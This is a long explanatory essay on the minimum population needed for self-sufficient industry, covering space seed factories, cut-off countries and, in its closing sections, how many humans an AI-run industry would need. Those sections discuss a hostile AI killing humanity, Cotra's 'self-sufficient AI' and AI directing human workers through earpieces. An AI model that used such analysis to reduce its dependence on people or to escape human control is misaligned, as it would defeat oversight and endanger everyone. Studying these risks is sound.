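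The plan puts no workers on the Moon, but it relies on remote operators on Earth for most of its duration, until the robots can manage without them. Metzger and colleagues expect this workforce to grow and to be expensive, but leave its cost out of their calculation. Turyshev gives a way to estimate its size. If each robot needs half an hour of human help a day, 100 robots take 50 hours of operators' time a day. At that rate, 100,000 robots would need about 10,000 operators working 1,800 hours a year each. If each robot needed only five minutes of help a day, they would need about 1,700.

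### Turyshev's tests

Turyshev recalculates how many usable parts the first 7.7-tonne set could make. The original model already allows for wear by retiring most machines at the end of each generation, so he examines their rate of output instead. The last column below, added here for illustration, shows how long the set would take to make a second generation weighing 19 tonnes, 2.5 times its own mass.

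| Assumption changed | Usable parts per year | Time to make the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 tonnes | 9 months |
| One part in five fails inspection | 19.6 tonnes | 1 year |
| Sunlight 40 per cent of the time, not 70 | 14.0 tonnes | 1.4 years |
| Each printer makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, not 0.5 | 4.9 tonnes | 4 years |
| All three | 2.2 tonnes | 8.6 years |

In the last case, machines that lasted eight years would wear out before they had finished building their replacements. The slow printers are a plausible assumption, since commercial models managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour when Metzger and colleagues wrote. They recognised that a generation might then take ten years, and suggested printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which they thought would easily reach one kilogram an hour. If robots took three times as long as planned to do the assembly, the project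 would have to land about 83 tonnes of equipment from Earth or extend its schedule by six to eight years.

Turyshev also calculates what it would take to renew the equipment in a settlement of 1,000 people with 30 tonnes each. About 1.5 tonnes per resident has to be replaced every year, and growth of 1 per cent adds another 0.3, so the settlement needs roughly 1,810 tonnes of new equipment a year. If it all comes from Earth, the site uses 11.8 megawatts of electricity on average. Making it all locally raises this to 19.5 megawatts, with a range of 17 to 26 depending on how long the equipment lasts. Supplying 19.5 megawatts would take about 195 reactors of 100 kilowatts each, the minimum size in a recent NASA solicitation for a surface reactor.

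The settlement would also need a high degree of automation. Suppose 500 of the residents each work 1,800 hours a year and spend a fifth of that time making equipment. Each would have to produce about 10 kilograms of finished, inspected machinery per hour of that work, including time spent mining and refining the materials.

Wear can slow the build-up to 30,000 tonnes or prevent it entirely. Starting with 3,000 tonnes and adding 3,000 a year would take nine years without wear and about 13 with it. Adding only 1,000 tonnes a year would take 27 years without wear, but with wear the stock would level off just below 20,000 tonnes.

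Turyshev's 100-tonne-a-year pilot plant shows how the startup period adds to the mass Earth must deliver. Importing the plant's products for ten years would take 1,000 tonnes of deliveries, and making them on site reduces this to 419 tonnes. The plant and its power supply weigh about 123 tonnes. Another 150 tonnes are finished products that Earth has to send during the three years the plant takes to reach full output. The remaining 146 tonnes are inputs and support that the plant continues to import. If the plant could work at full capacity from the first day, deliveries would fall to 284 tonnes.

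Seed-factory plans would face similar delays, and each generation's delay would hold up the next. Turyshev thinks pilot plants are a credible aim for the next 10 to 20 years and that renewing a broad range of industrial equipment will take further decades. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives a more enthusiastic account of self-replicating space industry, but also puts the time needed to establish it at several decades.

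Robots also break down. In one of Turyshev's examples, two robots can repair each other, and cutting the repair time from two days to six hours makes it eight times less likely that both will be out of action together. But the two may share software or a charging station, so a single fault could disable both. Once he includes an illustrative rate of shared faults, the faster repair reduces the risk by only about a quarter. A settler could restart the robots after such a fault, but a factory without people would need help from Earth or a backup that did not share the fault.

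### Handmer's objection

One of the three rules in Handmer's *Unpopular opinions in space* (2018) is that self-replicating robots do not exist. Bacteria copy themselves, so self-replication is physically possible, but they do not make computer processors. The only system that makes all its own machines is modern industry as a whole, which he says needs about a million kinds of specialist. He concludes that advanced industry in space would need thousands to millions of people.

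A million specialities are hard to reconcile with Handmer's own estimate of a million people for Mars. If half the people worked, each worker would have to cover two specialities, with nobody in reserve. He must therefore expect machines or simpler products to eliminate a large share of the specialities.

Metzger and colleagues have a good reply to the argument from specialists. Robots have to learn each skill only once, because operators can then copy it from one robot to all the others. This would remove the need to keep a pool of people in each field and train their successors, but the robots would still have to learn each skill the first time, with materials and conditions that no one has dealt with in a factory on Earth.

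A second objection, based on Handmer's U-shaped cost curve, is that full automation is rarely the cheapest choice. His book gives the example of new car models, which engineers and technicians first assemble by hand, while problems are still cheap to find and fix. Robots take over later and work faster, but they adapt less well to the unexpected. On Mars nearly every process would be new, so Handmer wants people there to learn how to build things as they go, and he calls a city with fully automated industry science fiction.

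Cost is a weaker reason to keep human workers in space than on Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath accept that people would keep some factory jobs on Earth because automating them would cost more. They think factories without workers would be useful mainly where a workforce would be very expensive. At Handmer's figure of $10 million a year to support one settler, a machine that replaced that person for ten years would be worth up to $100 million.

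After the ships stopped, hours of work would matter more than dollars, and Salotti's objection would apply, that a small group would spend more labour making and repairing robots than the robots saved. A seed factory could avoid this problem if its robots did that work themselves, so the argument again depends on whether such robots can exist.

### What robots can do so far

Some factories were already running with very few people when the NASA team met. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe an American machining line with three operators and a supervisor on each shift, doing work that would otherwise have taken 30 machines and 30 operators. They also report that the Japanese company Fanuc was planning a plant where robots would make robots. The plant would start with 100 supervisory staff and grow to 200, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for its output. Even a plant like this has to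 buy materials and components from other companies, whose workers are not included in its staff numbers.

Industrial robots have since become common. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million of them in factories at the end of 2024, mostly doing repetitive jobs such as welding and moving parts. Humanoid robots, on which Metzger's plan depends, have been used much less in factories. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours of running. That is more than 70 parts an hour, but loading parts is one task in a plant where people and other machines do the rest.

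In space, robots have mostly done maintenance and small experiments. Turyshev's survey, dated October 2026, includes a robot on the outside of the International Space Station that people on the ground control to swap batteries and electrical units of about 100 kilograms. A 180-kilogram printer aboard the station has made metal samples, and the European Space Agency retrieved the fourth in July 2026. In a test on Earth, three robots took about 100 hours of operation, spread over several weeks, to build a structure about a metre across from identical units. Turyshev thinks specialised machines will often do such repetitive construction more efficiently than humanoids.

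These results answer part of Handmer's objection, since robots can now handle, assemble and print things that people once had to, but they do not yet show that machines can replicate themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath proposed a more direct test on Earth, in which a robot given only metal bars, ingots and sheets would have to build a copy of itself and of the machines that make its parts. A later, harder test would supply only soil and ore. Nothing in Turyshev's survey comes close to passing either test, and he finds no demonstration of a self-maintaining robot fleet in orbit.

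### Plans for factories on the Moon

Musk expects robots to build factories on the Moon soon. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, reports that he first described the plan in February 2026 and repeated it to investors in August. The factories would make parts for Starmind, a planned satellite network to run AI systems in orbit. Robots would also help build an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon to send the satellites into space. Musk thought this could multiply Earth's economy by 1,000 or even a million "in terms of intelligence launched to space".

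He gave no details about the robots. Wall presumes they would be Optimus, the humanoid made by Musk's car company Tesla. They would travel on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which was still making test flights in August. Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that the most recent flight had released 20 communications satellites and returned to Earth, where a fire briefly broke out after splashdown. The flight was progress towards delivering cargo, but it provides little evidence about whether robots could build a factory once the cargo arrived.

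Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon was not a ludicrous idea, because satellites would take less fuel to launch in its weaker gravity. He said NASA also plans to have a permanent base there by 2032, with a nuclear reactor. But building the infrastructure would be extremely expensive, and SpaceX's space business lost $542 million in the quarter it had just reported.

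The plan could succeed commercially without making the Moon self-sufficient. In the remarks that Wall quotes, Musk mentions making solar panels and radiators on the Moon, but not computer chips. Panels and radiators are bulky, so making them there could greatly reduce the cargo shipped from Earth. If the chips and the robots' spare parts were still imported as vitamin parts, the factories would stop soon after deliveries ended.

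## Why the estimates differ, and what countries cut off from trade show

Even without robots, the estimates for industry are about a million-fold apart. Converting each population into hours of work makes them easier to compare:

*population = hours of work needed each year ÷ hours each person can give*

If half the residents work 1,800 hours a year, a settlement has 900 working hours per resident. Salotti's 110 settlers would then have about 100,000 hours a year to renew everything they use. A city of a million would have 900 million hours, and Stross's lower bound of 100 million people would have 90 billion. Salotti assumes longer working weeks, which roughly doubles the settlers' total but hardly narrows the gap.

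The division is harder than it looks, because the work needed depends on the population. Twice as many people wear out twice as many boots. But somebody has to know how to make a boot, and keep the tools in order, whether the settlement wants ten pairs a year or a thousand. Separating the two kinds of work gives:

*N = F ÷ (w − v)*

*N* is the population. *F* is the fixed work, the hours a year needed to keep every kind of product in production at all. *v* is the additional time needed to make what one resident uses up in a year, and *w* is the time each resident can give to production. This version is an illustration that none of the authors uses. The fixed work has the same effect as Salotti's sharing factors, since a larger population divides it among more people.

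All the inputs in the table below are invented, and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. The first row is a simple settlement in a mild environment. Teaching, health care, child care and government take 400 of each resident's 900 hours, so *w* is 500. Each resident's share of the equipment took 2,000 hours to make and lasts 20 years on average, so *v* is 100. That is fairly optimistic, because Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people has to replace about 1.5 tonnes of equipment per resident a year, and doing so in 100 hours would mean making 15 kilograms an hour.

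| Change | Fixed work *F*, hours a year | *w* − *v* | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kinds of product, each taking 200 hours a year to keep in production | 100,000 | 400 | 250 |
| 5,000 kinds | 1 million | 400 | 2,500 |
| 50,000 kinds | 10 million | 400 | 25,000 |
| 2,000 hours for each kind | 100 million | 400 | 250,000 |
| A hostile environment doubles all production work | 200 million | 300 | About 670,000 |
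| Equipment lasts 10 years | 200 million | 100 | 2 million |
| Equipment lasts 8 years | 200 million | 0 | No population is enough |

### Where the authors disagree

The range of essential products accounts for a factor of 100 in the table, more than any other input. The authors also disagree most about this input. Salotti's settlers do without computers, Handmer's must make their own, and Stross wants to keep airliners as well. Products are also hard to count. Handmer notes that Iceland's statistics office sorts traded goods into 4,468 categories, nine of them for cranberry juice. A settlement could manage with fewer kinds of juice, but a single category of machine parts may cover hundreds of items that cannot replace one another.

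The next disagreement is about how much labor each kind of product needs. At 200 hours a year per kind, one full-time worker can handle nine kinds. At 2,000 hours, each kind needs slightly more than one worker. Stross's estimate of 100 million people on Earth would require about 440 workers for each of 50,000 kinds of product, close to the 500 specialists in his example of a small field.

A settlement can reduce its fixed work by using general workshops instead of production lines, but then each item takes longer to make. If workshops cut *F* to a tenth and double *v*, the minimum in the row with 250,000 people falls to about 33,000. In the row with two million, no population would be large enough, because supporting each resident would take 800 hours of work a year and each resident can supply only 500. So Salotti could be right that simple methods suit a small group, and Handmer could be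 right that Mars requires mass production, depending on how harsh the place is and how long things last there.

Equipment wear has little effect on the required population when people have hours to spare. Halving the life of the equipment raises that population by only a third in the mild environment, but triples it in the hostile environment, which doubles the work. Salotti and Handmer both hope for durable machines, but neither has measured how long locally made equipment would last on Mars.

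Handmer gives a more general account of hostile environments. At any level of technology, a harsher environment lowers the number of people the land can support. It also raises the number needed to maintain the technology, because each worker gets less done. Once the number needed exceeds the number the land can support, no population is stable. He suggests that Jamestown and Roanoke, two early English colonies in North America, were close to that point. His graph has no units, so it can't show where Mars would be. In the illustration, a settlement whose equipment lasts 20 years reaches the limit when the environment makes production take five times as much work as in a mild one. A settlement whose equipment lasts ten years reaches it at two and a half times as much work.

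### North Korea and Cuba

Existing countries offer a check on the middle of the range, but it isn't obvious which ones count as self-sufficient. The smallest on Handmer's list was South Korea, but another chapter of his book says the smallest country able to make a sufficiently complete set of computer parts is probably Japan, with 127 million people. He also discusses two countries that had political reasons to want autarky but did not achieve it.

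North Korea has about 25 million people. It began with most of the peninsula's heavy industry and, as Handmer says, was at first ahead of South Korea. Handmer oversimplifies in saying that a continuing oil shortage then caused the total collapse of its mechanised farming and persistent starvation. North Korea lost cheap Soviet oil and much of its trade around 1991, and severe floods followed in 1995. The famine of the later 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. The decline was severe, but mechanised farming did not disappear. Farmers have since gone back to growing more than four million tonnes of grain in most years, though they have too little fuel and fertiliser, and many people are still malnourished.

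North Korea is also less isolated than its reputation suggests. China sends it crude oil by pipeline and accounts for well over 90 per cent of its recorded trade. North Korea came closest to autarky after its government closed the border in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. By 2021, recorded trade with China had fallen to about a tenth of its 2019 level. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 4.5 per cent in 2020 and hardly changed in the next two years.

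An economy of this size can therefore go without most imports for a while. But North Korea kept receiving oil, and two years is short compared with the life of most machinery. If equipment lasts 20 years on average, a country that replaced none of it would lose only about 10 per cent in two years. North Korea still depends on foreign electronics for some of its most important products. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, found nearly 300 foreign electronic components in a North Korean missile that landed in Ukraine in 2024.

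Cuba had about 11 million people when it lost its Soviet oil. Its economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993, and many farmers replaced tractors with oxen. Handmer says that Cuba took 20 years to recover, but official figures show output back at its old level a little sooner, by the mid-2000s. By then Venezuela was supplying cheap oil, so Cuba recovered by finding another supplier rather than by becoming self-sufficient. Handmer says that it still has to import or recycle practically all its advanced industrial products.

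A second cut-off began in January 2026, when the United States stopped Cuba's oil supplies. The country was already struggling to supply enough electricity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Agony in Cuba Amid Third Nationwide Blackout in Six Months* (2026). A nationwide blackout in July, the third that year, left 9.6 million people without power, according to South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026). By mid-October the national grid had collapsed eight times that year because of ageing power plants as well as scarce fuel, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026). Peralta (2026) reported in *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* that the blackouts were continuing in November.

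Cuba could reduce its need for oil by building more solar and wind power, but it would have to import much of the equipment. Rodríguez Peña (2026), in *Aislamiento energético en Cuba*, argues that the blockade prevents this shift as well as causing immediate hardship. A settlement could end up in the same position if it didn't try to replace its most import-dependent machines until the supply ships had stopped.

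### Iceland

Iceland is Handmer's main comparison for a Mars city because it is small, cold and remote. It had about 335,000 people when he wrote. He expects that if trade stopped, its standard of living would quickly fall to that of the eighteenth or nineteenth century, first as petrol ran out and then as parts of the electrical system failed and nobody in the country could make replacements.

Independent figures support the claim about fuel. According to Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues' *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), Iceland imports all its oil products and exports none. In 2022 it used 26 megawatt-hours of them per person, compared with 16 in New Zealand. If Iceland lost its petrol, geothermal heat and hydroelectric power would keep working until their equipment failed, so the country would not go straight back to 1800. It also produces more than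 five times the food energy its people need. Its transport ministry found that growing canola to make fuel for essential shipping could be feasible.

Handmer asks whether one very large container ship, carrying 200,000 tonnes of whatever the Icelanders chose, could prevent the decline indefinitely. That is only 0.6 tonnes per person. If the cargo were all spares, it would last about five months at the replacement rate in Turyshev's settlement. Icelanders need much less equipment to stay alive than settlers on Mars would, but even at a tenth of that rate the spares would last only four years. The ship would therefore have to bring mostly tools for making things. Iceland has no commercial deposits of metal ores and no oil on land, so some of those tools would soon run short of materials.

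### New Zealand and the first goods to fail

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks to islands, have looked at New Zealand in more detail. It has about five million people and exports nearly four times the food energy they eat. The philosopher Toby Ord thought it should get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagreed in a 2022 post about their research, arguing that dwindling fuel, the failure of irreplaceable parts and a loss of social cohesion could leave the country without industry and with farming at an eighteenth-century level. They present this as a possibility and do not calculate how likely it is or how long it would take.

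If New Zealand were cut off from trade, it would run short of fuel first. It closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and a study commissioned by MBIE, the ministry responsible for energy, describes the country as totally dependent on imported refined fuel. Companies and the government together are supposed to hold about 28 days' worth of diesel. Boyd and Wilson (2026) estimate in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that onshore fuel stocks could last about 160 days if only essential services received any.

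How long the fuel lasts depends greatly on what people consider essential. Boyd and colleagues calculated how much diesel it would take to feed the whole population on a single food, including transport from the farm to the processing plant. The figures exclude the rest of the chain, from the mill to the table.

| Use | Diesel a year |
|---|---|
| All farm machinery and other off-road farm use in 2019 | 295 million litres |
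| Feeding the population on dairy | 38.7 million litres |
| Feeding it on potatoes | 12.3 million litres |
| Feeding it on wheat | 5.4 million litres |

New Zealand's 28-day diesel reserve is about 284 million litres, which is not quite enough to run its farms for a year at their present output. The same amount could grow wheat for the whole population for about 50 years, but diesel does not keep that long, so the country would need a fresh supply. Growing the wheat would take about a quarter of New Zealand's grain land, and growing canola for biodiesel would take another 1 to 7 per cent. The land is available, but New Zealand makes hardly any biofuel and would have to build most of the refining capacity.

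Medicines would probably be the next to run out. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on where people would best withstand a global catastrophe, names fuel and medication as goods that can quickly become a problem on an island that doesn't make them. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that the country has some stores of both but no clear way to produce them during a long isolation. The effects of losing fertiliser, farm chemicals or electricity are less certain, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a 2025 study of how a city could feed itself.

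Spare parts would run out more slowly, and probably one at a time. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues warn in *Submission to the New Zealand Government* that isolation would also cut off the foreign expertise needed to keep infrastructure working. They list preparations the country should make, including biofuel production, coastal shipping and seed stores.

New Zealand had a partial test of being cut off from trade in 2026, after strikes on Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which its suppliers' crude oil passes. Boyd and Wilson report that within days petrol reached NZ$3 a litre and some stations began to run out, but tankers kept arriving. Xinhua's *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026) reports that in October a minister described supplies as consistent, and the government extended a contract for a diesel reserve equal to about nine days of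 national use. The crisis showed how small the country's fuel stocks were, but because trade never stopped, it did not show what would fail once they ran out.

An oil shortage is weak evidence of how many people a settlement needs, because a country without oil wells would lack petrol whether it had 300,000 people or 30 million, and a settlement on Mars would not run on imported petrol anyway. Shortages of medicines and machine parts are better evidence, because a larger population could spare more people to make them. But each of these countries has either kept importing medicines and machine parts or not yet faced a complete cut-off.

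### Why the countries may mislead

None of these countries built its industry to run without trade. Firms in an open economy make whatever they can sell at a profit and import the rest. *Diversifying our planetary portfolio*, a 2007 essay in The Space Review, argues that modern industry has sacrificed resilience to cut costs, and that a space settlement would have to do the opposite and build a compact industry that far fewer people could run. On this view, Iceland depends on imports because they were cheaper than local production, and a planned settlement of the same size could make much more of what it needs.

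New Zealand's history supports this. The University of Otago reports Wilson's view that the country has become less resilient since a study in the 1980s because it relies more on imported diesel and digital systems. Its population has grown by about half in the same period, which should have brought it closer to self-sufficiency if size were the main obstacle.

Import statistics can also exaggerate what a country needs. The largest part of Iceland's imports goes to its aluminium smelters, which export nearly everything they make. An analysis quoted by interest.co.nz suggests that only a fairly small number of New Zealand's imports are both essential and hard to replace, including energy, medicines, fertiliser and some core industrial parts. Making these goods could still require a great deal of industry, because a single medicine may take dozens of chemicals and machines that the country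 also imports.

A country that lost its trade could also put people and factories to new uses. Jehn and colleagues mention the American car plants that switched to making fighter planes in the Second World War, but add that some equipment is too specialised to convert. A chip factory, for example, cannot make vaccines. Another country the size of Cuba or North Korea might have done better than they did, because both have planned economies and face sanctions, and North Korea spends heavily on its armed forces.

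There are equally good reasons to think that these countries make self-sufficiency look too easy. They have air, soil and rain, as well as roads and buildings from before the cut-off. They can smuggle goods, strip old machines for parts, and wait for a friendly government to send oil. They can also fall back on older methods, such as using an ox when a Cuban farmer's tractor stops, but a settlement on Mars has no older way to make air. Jehn and colleagues think that some islands, such as Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, could keep up a traditional way of life even after a global catastrophe. These islands have almost no heavy industry, so people on a warm island need practically no industry to survive.

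The evidence from these countries counts most against the idea that a settlement would become self-sufficient simply by growing to a million people. New Zealand has five times as many people and Cuba nearly ten times, yet neither makes the full range of machines it depends on. This evidence doesn't rule out a self-sufficient city of a million designed for the purpose, with better machines. It is barely relevant to Salotti's 110 settlers, who would live in a way no country has tried.

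### Measurements that would narrow the range

Engineers could measure most of the disputed quantities on Earth for far less than a settlement would cost. To count the essential products, they could start with one air plant and list all its parts, then the machines and materials needed to make each part, and continue until the list stopped growing. They could then remove items and see whether they could still build and repair the plant. If the list for air, water, power and food ended after a few hundred products, the low estimates would be much more plausible. If it kept growing into the tens of thousands and included computer chips, Handmer would be right to require them.

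The useful measurement for scale is how many products a small team can keep making. In a trial, ten people each working 1,800 hours a year could receive drawings, tools and raw materials for 100 kinds of part. If they were still making usable parts of all 100 kinds after several years, the fixed work would be at most 180 hours a year for each kind, about what the first row of the table assumes. If they could manage only ten kinds, it could be up to 1,800 hours. The team would also have to train replacements during the trial, or the result would leave out one of the main burdens that Stross describes.

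Measuring wear would require testing many machines. In the table, two million people are enough if machines last ten years, but no population is enough if they last eight. If failures come at a steady rate and each failed pump is replaced, a two-year test of 100 pumps would produce about 20 failures in the first case and 25 in the second, which is too close to tell apart. With 1,000 pumps, the numbers would be about 200 and 250, and the difference would be clear. The pumps would have to be made in the kind of workshop the settlement would have, and run in cold and dust. Turyshev cites studies that use repair records from the International Space Station, but those records cover equipment made in factories on Earth.

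The extra work of a hostile environment is probably the easiest to measure. The same crew could build and repair the same machines in an ordinary workshop and then in a sealed habitat, wearing pressure suits for the outdoor jobs. They would have to count the hours spent looking after the suits, airlocks and air supply. If the total were twice the ordinary hours, the table's assumption would be about right. If it were five times, even equipment that lasted 20 years would not be good enough.

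These trials would not show whether the parts of a settlement work together. To test this, Turyshev proposes that before a settlement relies less on Earth, it must renew its indispensable equipment, and the machines that produce it, while imports are stopped, and also refill its reserves. Residents of a small island could attempt something similar, with an emergency store that they agreed not to touch. The trial would have to outlast the equipment, which probably means 20 years or more. A two-year trial might go well mainly because most of the original machines were still running.

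## Competing views on how many people an AI-run industry needs

AI systems, like settlers on Mars, depend on equipment that wears out. They run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people still do most of the physical work this requires. Writers on AI risk have therefore asked how many people an AI-run industry would need. The term covers the mines, power plants, factories and data centres that AI systems might direct, with or without human workers.

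The question matters because a hostile AI that killed everyone too early would also end itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looked at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. An essay by AI Impacts, a research group, argues that the AI would probably lose too, because power plants would stop as their parts broke and nobody replaced them. According to the essay, GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems, last five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, which has only a few companies at each step and relies on engineers' expertise, much of it unwritten.

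A chip lifetime of five to seven years puts *δ*, the yearly retirement rate in the renewal condition, between 14 and 20 per cent. If chips lasted six years on average and failed at a steady rate, half would be gone in just over four years. If the power supply failed, the rest would stop much sooner.

AI Impacts accepts that a capable AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain, but argues that the AI could not be sure of this without testing each skill. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and cannot make chips. The essay also argues that people could notice an AI making its own semiconductors much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. One reader agreed that a hostile AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought that the essay overlooked obvious ways to reduce the difficulties and that the interesting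 question was how many days.

### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, proposed a definite end point, self-sufficient AI. She defines this as a set of AI systems with enough chips, factories, power and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This is stricter than autarky, because a population that only maintained itself would not qualify. In Turyshev's notation, industry would have to produce at least (*δ* + *γ*)*K* a year, with *γ* above zero, until it reached some physical limit.

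The AI population could grow for a while without new factories, since more efficient software would let more copies run on the same chips. Cotra expects those efficiency gains to run out eventually. The AI systems would then have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build the facilities and power plants to run them. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

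An AI with all the necessary skills could still fail this test if people had never handed over the work. For example, if human crews still ran the power stations when everyone died, the AI might struggle to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the companies have so much to gain from automating.

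She forecasts that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether it exists, because people would still be doing odd jobs throughout the industry and it would be unclear how hard they would be to replace.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra asks how much output each sector would lose if people stopped working in it. So far, every major sector would lose all of its output. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase what a farmer can grow, but they would produce nothing without farmers. She calls the point at which machines can produce anything by themselves "adequacy". The next stage is "parity", when losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people, and the last is "supremacy", when output would rise if the people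 left.

To be self-sufficient, AI would have to be at least adequate at everything that goes into making and running AI systems. A sector that is 99 per cent automated can still fall short, just as a Mars settlement that makes 99 per cent of what it needs can fail, because the remaining 1 per cent may be essential.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

An AI-run industry might at some stage need some people but not many. Cotra discussed this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees, though neither has counted them. The guess also doesn't separate the core workforce, whose work directly keeps the industry running, from the support population that feeds, houses,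 treats and teaches those workers or depends on them.

Cotra asks Lee about a later stage, when a thousand people doing unskilled physical work might be enough. They would wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions, so none of them would need to be an expert in making chips. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He does think an AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

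Cotra and Lee were partly talking about different things. Cotra has in mind thousands of people who do the few jobs left over in almost fully automated factories, alongside millions of robots. Lee still thinks this is far too few, because the leftover jobs are scattered. People work in mines and forests, climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables. A robot might do 99 per cent of a job, but somebody has to be there for the last 1 per cent, and if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, that person has to be in Chile. Lee does not know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

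Scattering can greatly increase the number of people needed. As a rough example, a site that needs two hours of human work a day uses about 40 per cent of one person's working year of 1,800 hours. If the work can come up at any moment and cannot wait, someone has to be there around the clock. By Turyshev's calculation that takes 4.87 people, or 12 times as many. But plenty of work can wait. For example, a stockpile of ore could cover a stoppage at a mine until a travelling repair crew arrived, so one crew could look after many mines. Lee's argument is more convincing for a furnace or a power station, where a few hours' delay could do serious damage.

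Cotra and Lee may also be assuming that the industry would make different things. Lee counts the tasks in a modern civilisation, while an industry that existed only to support AI systems could stop making most consumer goods, except those its remaining workers needed. How much else it could drop is unclear. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Stross and Salotti also differ over what to make, since Stross keeps civil aviation and Salotti gives up computers.

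In Cotra's view, if an AI-run industry needed only a few thousand people, the cooperation of a small group could be enough to sustain it. Most of the safety that people gain from being needed would then disappear long before AI became fully self-sufficient.

### What AI direction could save

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how much AI could do by directing human workers, without better robots. Their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, is a research note from the research group Forethought, and they call it rough. They expect AI to direct workers first because this requires only better AI. Workers would carry phones or other sensors so that the AI could watch what they did and advise each of them in real time. The AI would also reorganise whole factories.

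In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar think AI guidance through an earpiece could double the average worker's output, and that better-run organisations could triple it again. The number of manual workers might also double as people lost office jobs to AI. Together these changes would multiply total output by 12, which they round to about 10. On LessWrong, a reader passed on an objection from David Manheim, who thought the estimate relied too heavily on a normal distribution of workers' abilities. If the best workers are many times better than average, copying their methods could raise output much further, depending on how much of their advantage an AI can pass on through an earpiece.

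Only the first two gains, about sixfold together, reduce the number of people needed for a given output, because the third comes from adding workers. If the first two applied in full to the industry behind AI, they would reduce Cotra's tens of millions of people to millions. Reaching thousands would take roughly another thousandfold reduction. Unless the industry also became much smaller or simpler, robots would have to provide nearly all of that reduction, so Lee is right that earpieces alone would not be enough.

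In the next stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, robots gradually take over the physical work until people do only the tasks where they have a strong advantage, and eventually none. Davidson and Hadshar expect machines in many factories to make parts for one another and reproduce the whole system together, rather than individual robots to copy themselves. This avoids the main difficulty of the 1980 seed factory, fitting every necessary machine into 100 tonnes, but it means the smallest self-sufficient system could be enormous.

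Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with present physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* mostly leaves out robots building robots, because this would start to matter only once many capable robots were already at work.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar doubling time using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculates that if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as possible, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and would have nobody to staff extra factories.

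Binder also considers what would happen if machines could not do every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. By the same reasoning, if people had to do only Lee's last 1 per cent, output could grow a hundredfold. This is a good reply to the claim that a few tasks that machines cannot do would prevent rapid growth. It does not apply to an industry with no people, because the other 19 tasks may be useless if nobody does the twentieth.

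Growth could also cancel the saving in labour. An industry that automated 95 per cent of its work and then grew 20-fold would need as many people as before. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines, hire people for the rest, and expand the whole system. The number of people AI depends on might therefore hardly fall for years, even as automation advanced quickly.

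### Whether robots last long enough

Companies already make humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that they are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once, and the remaining question would be how many there were. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing.

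Binder agrees with Cotra about this. He points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could probably do most tasks if people redesigned other machines for them, for example with bigger knobs.

Lee worries more about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee thinks that if AI systems needed only a thousand bodies, they could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them, but that this would be impractical with millions.

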